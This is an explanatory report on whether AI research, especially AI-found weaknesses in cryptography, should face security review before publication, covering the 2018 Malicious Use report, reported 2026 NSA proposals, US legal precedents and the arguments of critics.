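# When AI research should be reviewed for security before publication

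## The question and the terms it uses

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) publish most of what they find, usually online and often with the code. This lets other researchers check the work and build on it, but it also lets anyone who wants to attack a person, a company or a computer network read the same papers. One proposed response is pre-publication security review, which assesses whether publishing a result would help attackers. A review can end in release, delay, redaction, restricted sharing or withholding. Computer security and biology have had versions of this review for years, and people have disagreed since at least 2018 about whether AI should have one too.

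### What the 2018 report asked

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) put the question in the form that later writers took up. The report grew out of a workshop at the University of Oxford in February 2017. Its 26 authors' affiliations included universities, policy institutes, the AI laboratory OpenAI and the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation. Most of the report surveys threats, such as automated hacking, drone attacks and forged video. It discusses publication near the end, as one of four areas for further research.

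Brundage and colleagues granted that openness had clear benefits, but worried that sharing every new capability by default also gives malicious people better tools. In 2018, laboratories sometimes held results back, but mostly to protect intellectual property or to stop a rival from reaching a result first. Brundage and colleagues asked whether security might also be a reason, and whether some kinds of result should go through a risk assessment to decide how openly to publish them. Their two examples were work on digital security and adversarial machine learning, the study of how to make a model fail on purpose, for instance by altering a picture slightly so that an image classifier mislabels it.

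They then raised the opposite possibility, that such measures might be premature "before AI systems are more widely used in critical systems" and until people knew better which technical research was most relevant to security. In that case, they asked, under what conditions would review become appropriate? A critical system is one whose failure would cause serious harm, such as a power grid, a payment network, a hospital device or a weapon.

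They left the question open and recommended no rule. Their stated aim was to start a discussion "rather than propose a specific solution", and none of the report's four headline recommendations calls for holding papers back. Some passages do lean towards review. The summary says openness needs rethinking, starting with risk assessment before publication, and a later passage counts such assessment among the practices that will be vital if the best defences reach mainly governments and large companies. But the authors also warned against using misuse as an excuse for secrecy whose real motive is competition. OpenAI's *Preparing for malicious uses of AI* (2018), a short summary by three of the co-authors, lists assessments for "certain bits of research" only as a potential solution. Citing the 2018 report as a call for review, or as a finding that review was premature, misreads it.

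### What a review decides, and who carries it out

Brundage and colleagues described a pre-publication risk assessment as analyzing what would happen if a capability became widely available, and using that analysis to decide whether and how much to publish. This report uses "security review" in a slightly narrower sense, to cover help to attackers but not other harms such as accidents or unfair treatment.

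How much of a piece of research to publish matters as much as whether to publish it. Many groups already publish the source code of a learning algorithm without the settings that make it work well, or describe a system but leave out one crucial component. The less they share, the more skill and computing power others need to recreate the result, which lowers the risk of misuse but also slows down legitimate researchers. In *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*, Hagendorff (2019) set out the options on a scale from the bare idea, through pseudocode, training data, trained models and source code, to a ready-made product.

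When to release research and who receives it are separate choices. *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019) lists several options for each. A laboratory can set a release date, wait for an outside event such as another group's replication, release weaker versions before stronger ones, or reassess the risk every couple of months. It can publish to everyone, approve applicants one at a time, or share only with organisations that have passed an audit. Reviewers can therefore combine options, for example by releasing the finding now, the code later, and the most dangerous tool only to a few trusted defenders.

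Two papers from 2026 show what this looks like in practice. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* examines how manipulators could use public posts to influence AI search engines. It publishes its measurements on the grounds that vendors already sell this kind of manipulation and that defenders need the numbers more than manipulators do, but it leaves out the templates for generating the content. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* examines self-spreading malicious programs driven by AI. Its researchers told several Canadian government entities about the threat, and those conversations shaped their prepublication review, their plans for controlling access and their choice of what to publish.

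In both cases the researchers made the decision themselves, but the definition doesn't require that. An employer, a committee or a government agency could decide instead. Google stated in 2019 that it did not make research available without first reviewing the potential for abuse. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a committee for each decision to withhold a result, with members who sign a public log under their own names and a new panel to hear appeals. Most of the controversy is about review by government agencies.

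Much published work shows little sign of any such weighing. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) covers 54 papers on AI agents that carry out cyberattacks on their own. In 57% of them, the researchers acknowledged that the work was dual-use, meaning that it could be used for harm as well as good, but only 15% reported a concrete countermeasure. These figures cover only what researchers wrote down, and those who published without code, as 43% of the papers did, may have had security in mind without mentioning it.

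### Four practices that resemble it

Large AI conferences run an ethics review, which is broader than a security review but easily mistaken for one. At NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, safety and security is one of eight areas that ethics reviewers consider, alongside matters such as copyright, privacy and environmental impact, according to NeurIPS's *2024 Ethics Reviewers Guidelines* (2024). Ethics reviewers mainly see papers that the ordinary reviewers flag. They advise on risks and suggest changes, but the ordinary reviewers and programme chairs decide whether to accept a paper, as NeurIPS (2026) explained in its call for volunteers. Papers can be rejected on ethical grounds, but this is rare and reserved for gross violations. NeurIPS's *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers* (2023) directs reviewers to expect defences or other mitigations in a paper that presents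 a new attack on AI models. This is a kind of security judgement, but it usually improves the paper and seldom stops its publication.

Safety testing before release measures what a model can do, whereas a security review before publication considers what readers could do with a finding. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that President Donald Trump signed on June 2, 2026, invites developers to share certain new models with the federal government up to 30 days before other partners get access. The law firm McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* makes clear that sharing is voluntary. The White House also told agencies to build a classified process for measuring what such models can do in cyberattacks. Testing models does not replace reviewing papers, because a paper may come with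 no model, and a model that does well in testing may rest on a technique that its makers would be unwise to describe. The two overlap when researchers want to publish the model itself, as with OpenAI's staged release of its text generator GPT-2 in 2019.

Classification is a legal act of government with limited reach. Under the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), only the president, the vice president and officials with delegated authority can classify information in the first place. The US government must own or control the information, or have produced or commissioned it, and the official must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure would do. Cryptology is eligible for classification. Basic research with no clear relation to national security is exempt. The White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*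 (1985) made classification the means of controlling federally funded research at universities and laboratories where national security requires control, and left the products of fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible. The Defense Department reaffirmed that policy in 2010, according to the National Academies.

A finding that a company makes with its own staff and money will normally fall outside the order's test of ownership or control, so a government that wants to see it first needs the company's consent or some other legal power. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) points to two older statutes that provide such a power: the Atomic Energy Act, which makes nuclear weapons design secret by default, and the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which lets the government block publication of patent applications. This gap matters now because the US National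 Security Agency is considering requiring a first look at significant findings in AI-backed code-breaking, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* (2026).

The phrase "pre-publication review" has two other meanings. The US government uses it for vetting manuscripts that people must submit because they signed a nondisclosure agreement. Scher uses it for a measure under a possible treaty to halt frontier AI research, in which inspectors would read results before publication to check that nobody had done forbidden work. That measure is meant to stop AI from advancing, regardless of who would benefit from the paper.

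Coordinated disclosure is the practice most closely related to security review before publication. It means telling those who can fix a weakness first and publishing it later, usually after a fix or a set period. Many people call it responsible disclosure, and computer security researchers practise it routinely. In its code of ethics, NeurIPS also expects it of authors who expose a vulnerability in somebody's system. It is one possible outcome of a review, and it assumes that somebody can fix the weakness. Brundage and colleagues were unsure how well the practice would apply to AI. They asked who should be warned, how much notice was fair, and what the equivalent of a software patch would be for an AI model.

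### Research on AI and research done with AI

The 2018 report dealt with research on AI, which is work about AI systems themselves, such as new training methods or attacks on models. Research done with AI uses it to find results about something else, such as a weakness in an encryption scheme. In 2019, Hagendorff drew an early version of this distinction, between the knowledge that a machine-learning system outputs and the knowledge of how to build one. The outputs he discussed were mostly things like guesses about a person's intimate traits. By 2026 the outputs could be scientific discoveries, and *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) raises the possibility that unconditional openness is no longer viable for some of them, especially biological ones.

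The distinction changes what "premature" means. Suppose someone finds a new way to fool image classifiers. If nobody relies on image classifiers for anything important, publishing the trick puts few people at risk, and the doubt that Brundage and colleagues raised is reasonable. The risk grows as hospitals, carmakers and armies come to depend on them. Reviewing this kind of research therefore protects little until AI is in critical use.

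Suppose that an AI system makes a discovery in cryptanalysis, the study of how to break encryption and digital signatures. The discovery could harm anyone who relies on the encryption, including banks, their customers and people who send private messages. They would be at risk even if no critical system ran on AI, because the risk depends on whether critical systems use encryption, and they have for decades. The US government was already trying, without lasting success, to control the use and export of advanced encryption programs in the 1990s.

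Some work falls on both sides of the line. The study of AI-driven worms is research on AI because it examines what AI agents can do, but a worm's victims need not be running any AI. Voice cloning, which Brundage and colleagues offered as a capability that might be too risky to publish in full, is similar because its victims would be people who trust a familiar voice. The 2018 wording about AI in critical systems suits attacks on AI models but fits these cases badly. It is safer to ask in every case what a result could be used to attack and how much depends on that target.

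### Three conditions and three positions

Put that way, the first doubt from 2018 becomes the deployment condition, which is met when the systems a result could be used to attack are widely used in settings where failure does serious harm.

The second doubt leads to the identification condition, which requires that reviewers can tell before publication which technical work is most relevant to security. Brundage and colleagues were themselves uncertain about this, and asked whether anyone could say "in advance and with high confidence" which capabilities were ripe for abuse.

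Later debate added the delay condition, which is that holding a result back gives defenders time they can use before others find it. The 2018 report touched on this idea when it described software makers fixing a flaw before its discoverer publishes. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, broke the condition into separate questions: whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, for instance through rediscovery (someone else independently finding the same result); whether an effective defence exists; and how hard it is to get that defence to everyone who needs it.

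Some of the disagreement does not depend on these conditions. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, observed that someone who treats openness as a fundamental value may reject any restriction on principle. In most cases, though, they expected the dispute to depend on beliefs that evidence can inform, about how large the risks of openness and of restriction are, whether restriction works, and whether much more dangerous systems are coming soon. One risk of restriction is that it can concentrate control over AI in a few wealthy laboratories and nations.

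People take three positions on this question. Some think governments should now review some research before it is published. Others think review is premature, or would do more harm than good even if the time were right. A third group would limit review to a narrow range of work and have researchers and laboratories run it.

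## The case for government review now

Until 2026, the argument for government review was mostly about capabilities that AI might develop. That changed when American AI companies found mathematical weaknesses in encryption already in use, reported them to the US government and withheld the details from everyone else. Someone has to decide who learns about such findings and when, and supporters of government review think it should be the state.

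### From private reports to public warnings

VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the Trump administration and the leading AI companies began talking in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had made much faster progress than expected on the mathematics that could break encryption. They reported this to the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects the government's own systems, and to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's unit for testing AI models. They had not broken encryption, but they believed they plausibly could if they used enough computing power.

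The administration asked all three companies to pause this work, but VandeHei could not establish whether they all did. Reuters reported on December 6 that they had, in a story that Geo News published as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Its two anonymous sources said that Google had effectively stopped its cryptography research in November, and one of them said that Anthropic's had been on hold since October. The Information and The New York Times had already described pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic. All this reporting appears to rest on unnamed sources, possibly the same ones. Still, no company denied the pauses when Reuters asked. Google and Anthropic did not respond, and OpenAI would not go beyond its joint statement with Anthropic.

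On December 2, the NSA publicly urged the owners of the government's most sensitive classified and military networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography (encryption and signature methods designed to withstand attack by quantum computers). The same day, it joined the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to protect civilian networks, and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director in announcing that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in current use. The agencies added that these discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). Eight technology companies, including Apple, Microsoft and the three AI developers, backed the call to upgrade.

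The NSA did not identify the companies or the algorithms (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*), but its technical guidance offered clues. It told operators to remove several methods that it does not approve for national security systems, including some that secure websites, sign software and support cryptocurrencies, though it did not claim that anyone had broken them. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the list that the secret finding might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect much of the web, and that the attack might not need a quantum computer. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, collected this and other guesses, and reported that the experts who knew the answer had sworn to keep it secret. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets the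 civilian standards, posted a short statement on December 3 that named no algorithms either.

Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed the findings on December 5 in their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). Researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The flaws had always existed because they lay in the underlying mathematics. They did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were unrelated to the lattice cryptography work that Anthropic had published on November 30. The companies had reported the flaws promptly and consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

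This was already a pre-publication security review, and it ended in partial disclosure. The companies confirmed that the weaknesses existed but withheld how to exploit them. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that the White House publicised their statement alongside one from Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Clayton said it was critical that the companies act responsibly, as they had committed to do in what he called the White House Accord, and that their cooperation with the government was essential to national security. One day later, Reuters reported that the NSA was considering firmer measures than cooperation.

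### What the NSA is reportedly considering

The proposal closest to a review of research before publication would give the NSA a first look at any significant findings in AI-backed code-breaking. Reuters did not describe what the agency could do after seeing them. If a company only has to send a copy, it can still publish when it likes, and the NSA gets some warning. If the company has to wait for an answer, the rule can delay publication. If the NSA can refuse, the rule works as a licensing system. Much of the legal and practical argument depends on which of these the agency intends.

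The NSA is also considering requiring people in the AI industry to hold US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work. This would control who does the research, whether or not it is published. It would affect foreign staff most, because companies would have to seek exemptions for them or restrict key research to Americans. Another measure would limit commercial AI users' ability to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms. Anthropic and OpenAI had announced the day before that they were strengthening such safeguards on their commercial and internal models.

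Reuters could not determine whether the NSA meant these proposals as formal requirements, how widely they would apply, how the government would impose them, which agency would police them or how the NSA would enforce a clearance rule. The NSA had shared them with AI companies, but nobody outside those talks can tell whether the proposals would cover, for example, a university cryptographer who uses a commercial model.

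On December 8 the NSA responded that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports", according to *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats* (Lotz, 2026). It described its work with the companies as a joint defence against foreign spies. A second Reuters story, *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (The Straits Times, 2026), treated the statement as an apparent reply to the reports of restrictions and pauses. But *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) noted that the NSA did not address whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their cryptography research. The denial is compatible with what Reuters reported, since an agency can ask three companies to stop one line of work without slowing AI in general.

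### Why supporters want the state to decide

The NSA has not publicly defended the reported rules, so the case for them has to come from official warnings, reporting on what officials fear, and outsiders who agree.

The first argument for government review now is that much depends on encryption, and people can replace it only slowly. A maker of flawed software can usually send its customers a patch, but when the flaw is in the mathematics of a common standard, every organisation that uses the standard has to find it in its own systems and replace it. Some equipment keeps the same encryption for its whole working life. In June 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to move their most important systems to post-quantum methods by 2030 for exchanging keys and by 2031 for digital signatures, and to finish the rest by 2035. *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought,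 2026) gave agencies their instructions two days later. Even Anthropic and OpenAI, which knew the weaknesses, expected their own migration to last into the first half of 2027. If someone published a practical attack in the meantime, attackers could have it years before the last vulnerable system was replaced.

Some of the damage would be irreversible. According to the NSA, adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read once they have the means. A bank or a ministry can change its encryption, but it cannot re-encrypt a copy that a foreign service has already made. Holding back the decryption method delays the reading of that copy, and many secrets lose their value with time. The officials who make this argument also think time is short. In June, the cyber agencies of the United States and its four closest intelligence partners said in NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies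 Statement* (2026) that they expected frontier AI to transform attack and defence within months.

Supporters also worry about theft. VandeHei reported that intelligence officials fear China could steal the companies' work and use it to crack encryption, and remarked that the companies secure and police themselves. The NSA's December 8 statement was also about foreign services targeting the companies' models, research and people. This danger is a good reason for better security, and possibly for clearances or a pause, but it is a weaker reason for reviewing papers, because a spy inside a company can steal findings before they are published. A supporter could reply that the NSA can't help guard a finding it doesn't know about, and that by seeing papers first, the NSA would at least learn where the dangerous material is.

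The state also has knowledge that no company can look up. According to VandeHei, the NSA is the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the top models and handle an encryption crisis. The NSA also knows, for example, which government systems still use a weak algorithm and what foreign services have already collected. A company might correctly judge that an attack is too expensive for criminals without knowing that a particular adversary would gladly pay for it.

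This argument has some historical support. In the 1970s the NSA advised IBM on the cipher that became the US Data Encryption Standard, and outsiders suspected that the agency had planted a hidden weakness. In 1990 academic cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, a powerful general method of attack, and the standard proved remarkably resistant to it. Don Coppersmith, one of IBM's designers, revealed in 1994 that the team had known about the method by 1974, had strengthened the cipher against it, and had kept quiet after discussions with the NSA. So the agency could recognise a dangerous technique long before academics published it, and keeping it secret protected real systems. But the NSA had also persuaded IBM to accept a shorter key, which made the cipher easier to break by trying every possibility. Because the agency both protects codes and breaks them,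 it does not always want the strongest protection. Soghoian raised the same concern about 2026, saying that only people with access to classified information can know whether the NSA had already found these weaknesses and kept them for its own use.

Companies have conflicts of interest too. An AI developer that breaks a famous algorithm has reason to publicize the result, because it shows how good the developer's model is and a rival may announce first. The developer also has reason to play down the danger, because it sells models that might repeat the attack. Announcements can also move markets. Caputo and colleagues reported that bitcoin plunged and cybersecurity shares soared after the December warnings. On this view, a business with a product to sell should not decide when to announce. Anthropic and OpenAI reported their findings promptly and kept their methods private, which somewhat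 eases the worry, but their conduct is weaker evidence of how a company with fewer ties to Washington would behave.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accepts that the government should have the final say. *OpenAI's Altman says US government to oversee cryptography* (Kitson, 2026) reports that he called cryptography a "huge national security issue" on a podcast broadcast on December 6. He thought the government was right to claim decisions about how the work proceeds and "who sees what when". A longer excerpt in *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes a technical reason. People who design new encryption have to look for attacks on it, and those attacks may also work on older encryption that is still in use. Defensive work can therefore help attackers, and the order in which people find attacks, check replacements, install them and publish matters a great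 deal.

Altman has a stake in the matter, since OpenAI benefits from good relations with the government and a large company could manage a system of clearances more easily than a small rival. But Altman was also offering to give up control over some of OpenAI's results, which companies rarely do gladly. The claim was also narrow, because Altman described encryption as a special case in which the government's interest is especially strong. That leaves open what should happen to research on AI itself, the subject of the 2018 report.

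Mowshowitz, a writer who favours slowing AI development, also supports the government's right to decide, because someone must and the government is by far the best equipped. But Mowshowitz is much less sure that the pause is a good decision. Mowshowitz estimates that it gains between a few months and a year or two, during which nobody learns exactly what is about to break. Many critics don't think the NSA should have the authority at all, and Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not.

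### What the government can already require

Reuters could not say what legal instrument the NSA would use. The choice matters because American law makes it much easier to obtain a promise of secrecy than to impose secrecy without one.

The simplest route to government review is for researchers to promise to submit their work. People who receive a security clearance sign a nondisclosure agreement, and courts enforce such agreements strictly. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take the profits from a book by Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer who had broken a promise to submit it for review, even though the government did not claim in court that the book revealed secrets. Requiring AI researchers to hold clearances could therefore subject their papers to review, because each researcher would have agreed to it. The government would still need a legal basis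 for requiring clearances. It often requires them of private employees who do sensitive government work, but Reuters noted that it has rarely used them to restrict theoretical science.

Classification does not easily supply that basis, because a company's own discoveries normally fall outside it. If Anthropic gives the NSA a finding, the agency can classify its own analysis, but that alone does not give it control over Anthropic's original work. A federal criminal statute forbids publishing classified information about codes and code-breaking, but it applies only after an official has validly restricted the information. Classification can cover a company's work if the company does it under a government contract or builds on secrets the government has shared. One of Reuters's sources said that some non-American cryptographers could lose access to their own work if it were classified.

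Export controls cover more of what private companies do. The Commerce Department can require a licence before anyone sends controlled technology abroad or shares it with a foreign national inside the United States, and its control list includes systems designed for cryptanalysis and the technology for developing them. But the regulations exempt published information and the results of fundamental research, defined as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results people ordinarily publish and share widely. Research qualifies only if the researchers intend to publish it and are free to do so. A company that plans to put its proof online therefore has a good claim to the exemption, while one that keeps its methods secret, as Anthropic and OpenAI have decided to do, probably does not. Export controls thus restrict publication less than they restrict the sharing of findings that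 a company has already chosen to withhold.

National Security Decision Directive 189, the Reagan administration's 1985 policy on federally funded research, similarly excludes proprietary research, which businesses ordinarily keep to themselves, from its definition of fundamental research. The directive can help a mathematician working on a federal grant, but it offers little to an in-house team at an AI company. A later president can also replace it, and it allows restrictions that Congress has put into law.

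The government has a stronger legal case when it asks only for information. In 2023 the Biden administration used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute on industrial supply, to require developers of the most powerful models to report on their training and safety tests. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and the courts never settled whether the act authorized it. Officials might try a similar order to make companies send their code-breaking results to the NSA. That would let the agency see the results first without giving it the power to delay a paper.

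### The rule against prior restraint

A power to delay a paper's publication would face challenges under the US First Amendment. Courts are especially reluctant to allow prior restraint, or stopping speech before it happens instead of punishing it afterwards. In *New York Times v. United States* (1971), the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret government history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the government would have to show that disclosure would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the nation or its people. Lawyers have treated that as a working test ever since.

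The government has met this standard only once in a technical case, and the resulting order lasted about six months. In 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* planned to print an article by the journalist Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had never held a security clearance and had pieced the design together from public sources and interviews. The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act, and in *United States v. Progressive* Judge Robert Warren blocked the article. Warren doubted that it amounted to a recipe for a bomb, but accepted that it could help a medium-sized country build one faster. He reasoned that wrongly silencing a magazine was a serious harm, but that helping to cause a nuclear war would be far worse. The magazine appealed, but before the higher court could rule, a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter from another amateur researcher that contained much of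 the same information. The government dropped its case, and *The Progressive* published the article.

Supporters of review can fairly cite the case as evidence that a judge will stop a scientific publication when the stakes are high enough, even if the author used no stolen secrets. But it applies poorly to code-breaking, because Congress had specifically authorised injunctions to protect nuclear weapons information and has passed nothing comparable for privately discovered weaknesses in encryption. The government would also have to prove immediate damage, which would be harder because three federal bodies told the public on December 2 that the discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat. Its lawyer could answer that publishing the method would create the threat that secrecy had so far prevented. A judge would then want to know whether readers could use the method, and the companies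 themselves thought breaking encryption would take a great deal of computing power.

The Progressive case concerned a single article. A standing rule that every significant finding must go to the NSA before publication looks more like the system in *Bernstein v. United States*. Daniel Bernstein, then a mathematics graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted to publish a paper on an encryption method he had invented, along with the source code. In 1993 the State Department classed the material as munitions that needed an export licence, and Bernstein sued. The government later gave up its claim over the paper but still required a licence to put the code online. The Commerce Department took over the controls during the case.

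In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled two to one for Bernstein. It held that the First Amendment protected source code because cryptographers use it to express scientific ideas to one another. It found the licensing system unconstitutional because officials had almost unlimited discretion, faced no firm deadline for a final decision and did not have to defend a refusal before a judge. The full appeals court then withdrew the decision so it could rehear the case. The government relaxed its encryption rules in January 2000, before any rehearing, and the case ended without a binding appellate ruling. Reuters described the proposed clearances as potentially the most stringent US restriction on cryptographic technology since that failed attempt at control.

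Neither case shows that mandatory review is impossible, and the faults the Bernstein panel identified suggest how to write a more defensible law. Congress could limit review to attacks on widely used encryption, give the NSA a fixed number of days, and let the company publish unless the agency persuaded a judge to stop it. Even then, the agency would have to prove serious harm in each case. An open-ended duty to wait for the NSA's permission, imposed by officials without a statute, would probably fail. The government could therefore most easily bind the large companies that already cooperate, and would have the most trouble stopping a researcher who has signed no agreement and wants to publish.

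Since September 2021, China has required makers of network products to report a vulnerability to the industry ministry within two days of learning about it. Researchers generally may not publish a flaw before the maker has a fix, and may not give unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the maker. Western analysts suspect that Chinese intelligence also benefits from these reports, a concern similar to Soghoian's about the NSA. But the rules cover flaws in products, and it is less clear how they would apply to a discovery in pure mathematics.

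English courts have more freedom to stop a paper than American ones. In 2013 the High Court in London temporarily barred Flavio Garcia of the University of Birmingham and two colleagues from Radboud University in the Netherlands from publishing full details of a cipher used in car immobilisers. Volkswagen had asked for the order, and the judge thought the researchers had probably relied on improperly obtained confidential information. Their paper appeared two years later with one sentence missing. A company with a commercial interest was able to cause that delay without any government agency having to show a threat to the nation.

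### Reviewing models before their release

The US government already examines some AI models before their public release, and supporters of review might reasonably argue that it should do the same for research papers. When a developer shares a new model early under the June 2026 executive order, federal testers can try it on tasks that an attacker might attempt. The developer can use the testers' findings to strengthen safeguards or reconsider the release.

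Companies take part voluntarily, but they may be under considerable pressure. VandeHei, who compared the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime, reported that the NSA sometimes slows unreleased models and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. The article gives no names or legal basis for these decisions, so it is hard to tell whether the companies obeyed an order or took advice they felt unable to refuse. If the reporting is right, giving the government a first look at research could likewise begin as a courtesy and become a veto without any change in the law.

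The two kinds of review need different evidence. Model testers can set hundreds of tasks and count how many the model completes. Someone who reviews a paper on cryptanalysis has a single argument to assess, and has to judge whether an attack that is impractical today will stay impractical after other mathematicians have improved it. The remedies differ too. A company that offers its model through its own servers can add refusals, watch for suspicious use, ban a customer or withdraw the model altogether. Nobody can withdraw a proof once people have read it. That makes a mistaken decision to publish a paper harder to correct, and it is the best reason for reviewing papers separately. (A model whose weights anyone can download is closer to a paper in this respect.)

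They also differ in timing. Anthropic and OpenAI found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models, so the dangerous knowledge existed before any government pre-release review had to be complete. A federal test might show that a model is good at cryptanalysis without revealing what the company's researchers had already done with it.

Neither review protects much without the other. If the NSA persuades a company to withhold an attack, but the company then sells a model that can find the same attack, the attack stays secret only until a customer asks the model for it. This is presumably why the reported proposals pair a first look at findings with limits on commercial users. But those limits would bind only American companies, and only the models they still control.

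## The case that review is premature or harmful

Critics of government review often conflate two claims. One is that review is premature, meaning that it would be justified under the right conditions but those conditions do not hold yet. The other is that review is wrong in principle, however much people rely on the systems at risk. Once the deployment, identification and delay conditions are met, critics who think review is premature should accept it, but those who object in principle would still have no reason to.

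Few people hold without qualification either that review is premature or that it is harmful. Brundage and colleagues raised the first view in 2018, but only as a possibility. Some machine-learning researchers came closer to it in 2019, when they complained that OpenAI's GPT-2 was not dangerous enough to justify holding it back. The purest objection in principle comes from computer security, where some people have favoured full disclosure. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) defines this as sharing everything about an attack with the public immediately. Someone who believed in it would publish no matter how many people depended on the flawed product.

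Shafi Goldwasser, Christopher Soghoian, Daniel Castro and Paul Grubbs, the main critics of the NSA's reported plans in December 2026, argue that the plans would do harm, because of the research they would stop or because of who would be in charge. They do not say that companies should publish every attack at once, or that it is too early for review, which they could hardly say about encryption when it is already everywhere. Their objection does not fade as people rely more on encryption, and may get stronger, since more people would suffer from a badly tested algorithm.

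The objections also cover more than pre-publication review. In *NSA weighs security clearances for AI cryptography work, Reuters reports*, Constantin (2026) summarises the plans as a combination of clearances, limits on what commercial users can do and a first look at findings. Only the first look is a review of research before publication, and some of the best arguments against the package barely apply to it.

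### Trust that comes from surviving attack

Nobody has proved that the public-key encryption in everyday use is secure. AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* explains that it rests on the unproven assumption that some mathematical operations are easier to do than to undo. For instance, multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but recovering them from the product appears to be hard. The main evidence that such encryption is secure is that many capable people have tried to break it and failed. If fewer people try, or if they keep their results to themselves, everyone else has less reason to trust it.

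*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that people should welcome AI-found attacks, because confidence in a system should come from its ability to withstand scrutiny, not from an absence of attacks. Goldwasser is a mathematician at MIT who shared the 2012 Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography. Her example is the lattice research that Anthropic published on November 30, which concerns the mathematics behind leading post-quantum methods. The new quantum attack would need astronomical resources to threaten any deployed system. Goldwasser co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in reassuring people. According to Soghoian, though, outside cryptographers reached much the same verdict on this point.

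In two earlier cases, public attacks exposed weaknesses in candidates for US post-quantum standards. In July 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru, researchers in Belgium, published an attack on SIKE that recovered a key in about an hour on a single processor core. Researchers had studied SIKE publicly for years without finding it. In July 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found an attack that weakened the signature scheme HAWK. The attack cut the estimated security of one version from 128 bits to at most 108, and possibly to 81 (Aumasson, *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, 2026). Each lost bit halves an attacker's work, so losing 20 bits reduces that work about a millionfold, though the attack is still impractical. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

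Failed attacks are useful too. In the same work, Anthropic's model improved an attack on a version of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the cipher that protects most stored data and web traffic, with seven rounds of scrambling instead of the full ten. The cryptographer Aumasson thought the model's failure to find a stronger attack was perhaps more significant. A cleared team working in secret could also try and fail, but the public would have to trust its account.

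Outsiders also help establish whether an attack is real. In *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green warns that AI models are better at producing results that look real than at producing real ones. Anyone can check an attack like the one on HAWK by running the code against a weakened version of the scheme to see whether it recovers the key. Checking a small theoretical speedup, like the one against AES, takes much more expert attention. A government reviewer would need the same expert help and would have fewer people to ask.

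The best reply is that public testing helps only if people can replace a broken system in time. SIKE and HAWK were candidate standards, and dropping a candidate does little harm. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI reported affect cryptography already in use, which takes years to replace. Publishing an attack may expose everyone who still uses the affected system, even if it helps improve the next standard.

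Goldwasser largely accepts this. She calls responsible disclosure essential for findings that threaten deployed systems, particularly when people need time to assess and fix the problem, and she welcomes closer coordination between AI laboratories, security agencies and cryptographers. But she opposes slowing the research itself. Castro (2026) makes a similar argument in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank. He wants the United States to preserve open research and responsible disclosure while it speeds up the move to post-quantum methods.

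This narrows the dispute a good deal, because both accept that someone should sometimes assess a result and delay its publication, but oppose making that a reason to stop the research. Delaying publication and stopping research are hard to separate in cryptography, since, as Altman pointed out, people who test a new scheme may find an attack on an old one. But a pause in research would be harmful now, while governments and companies are choosing and installing the next generation of encryption. If researchers find a flaw this year, a standards body may have to drop one candidate. If they find the same flaw in 2035, everyone may have to migrate again.

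### Kerckhoffs's principle

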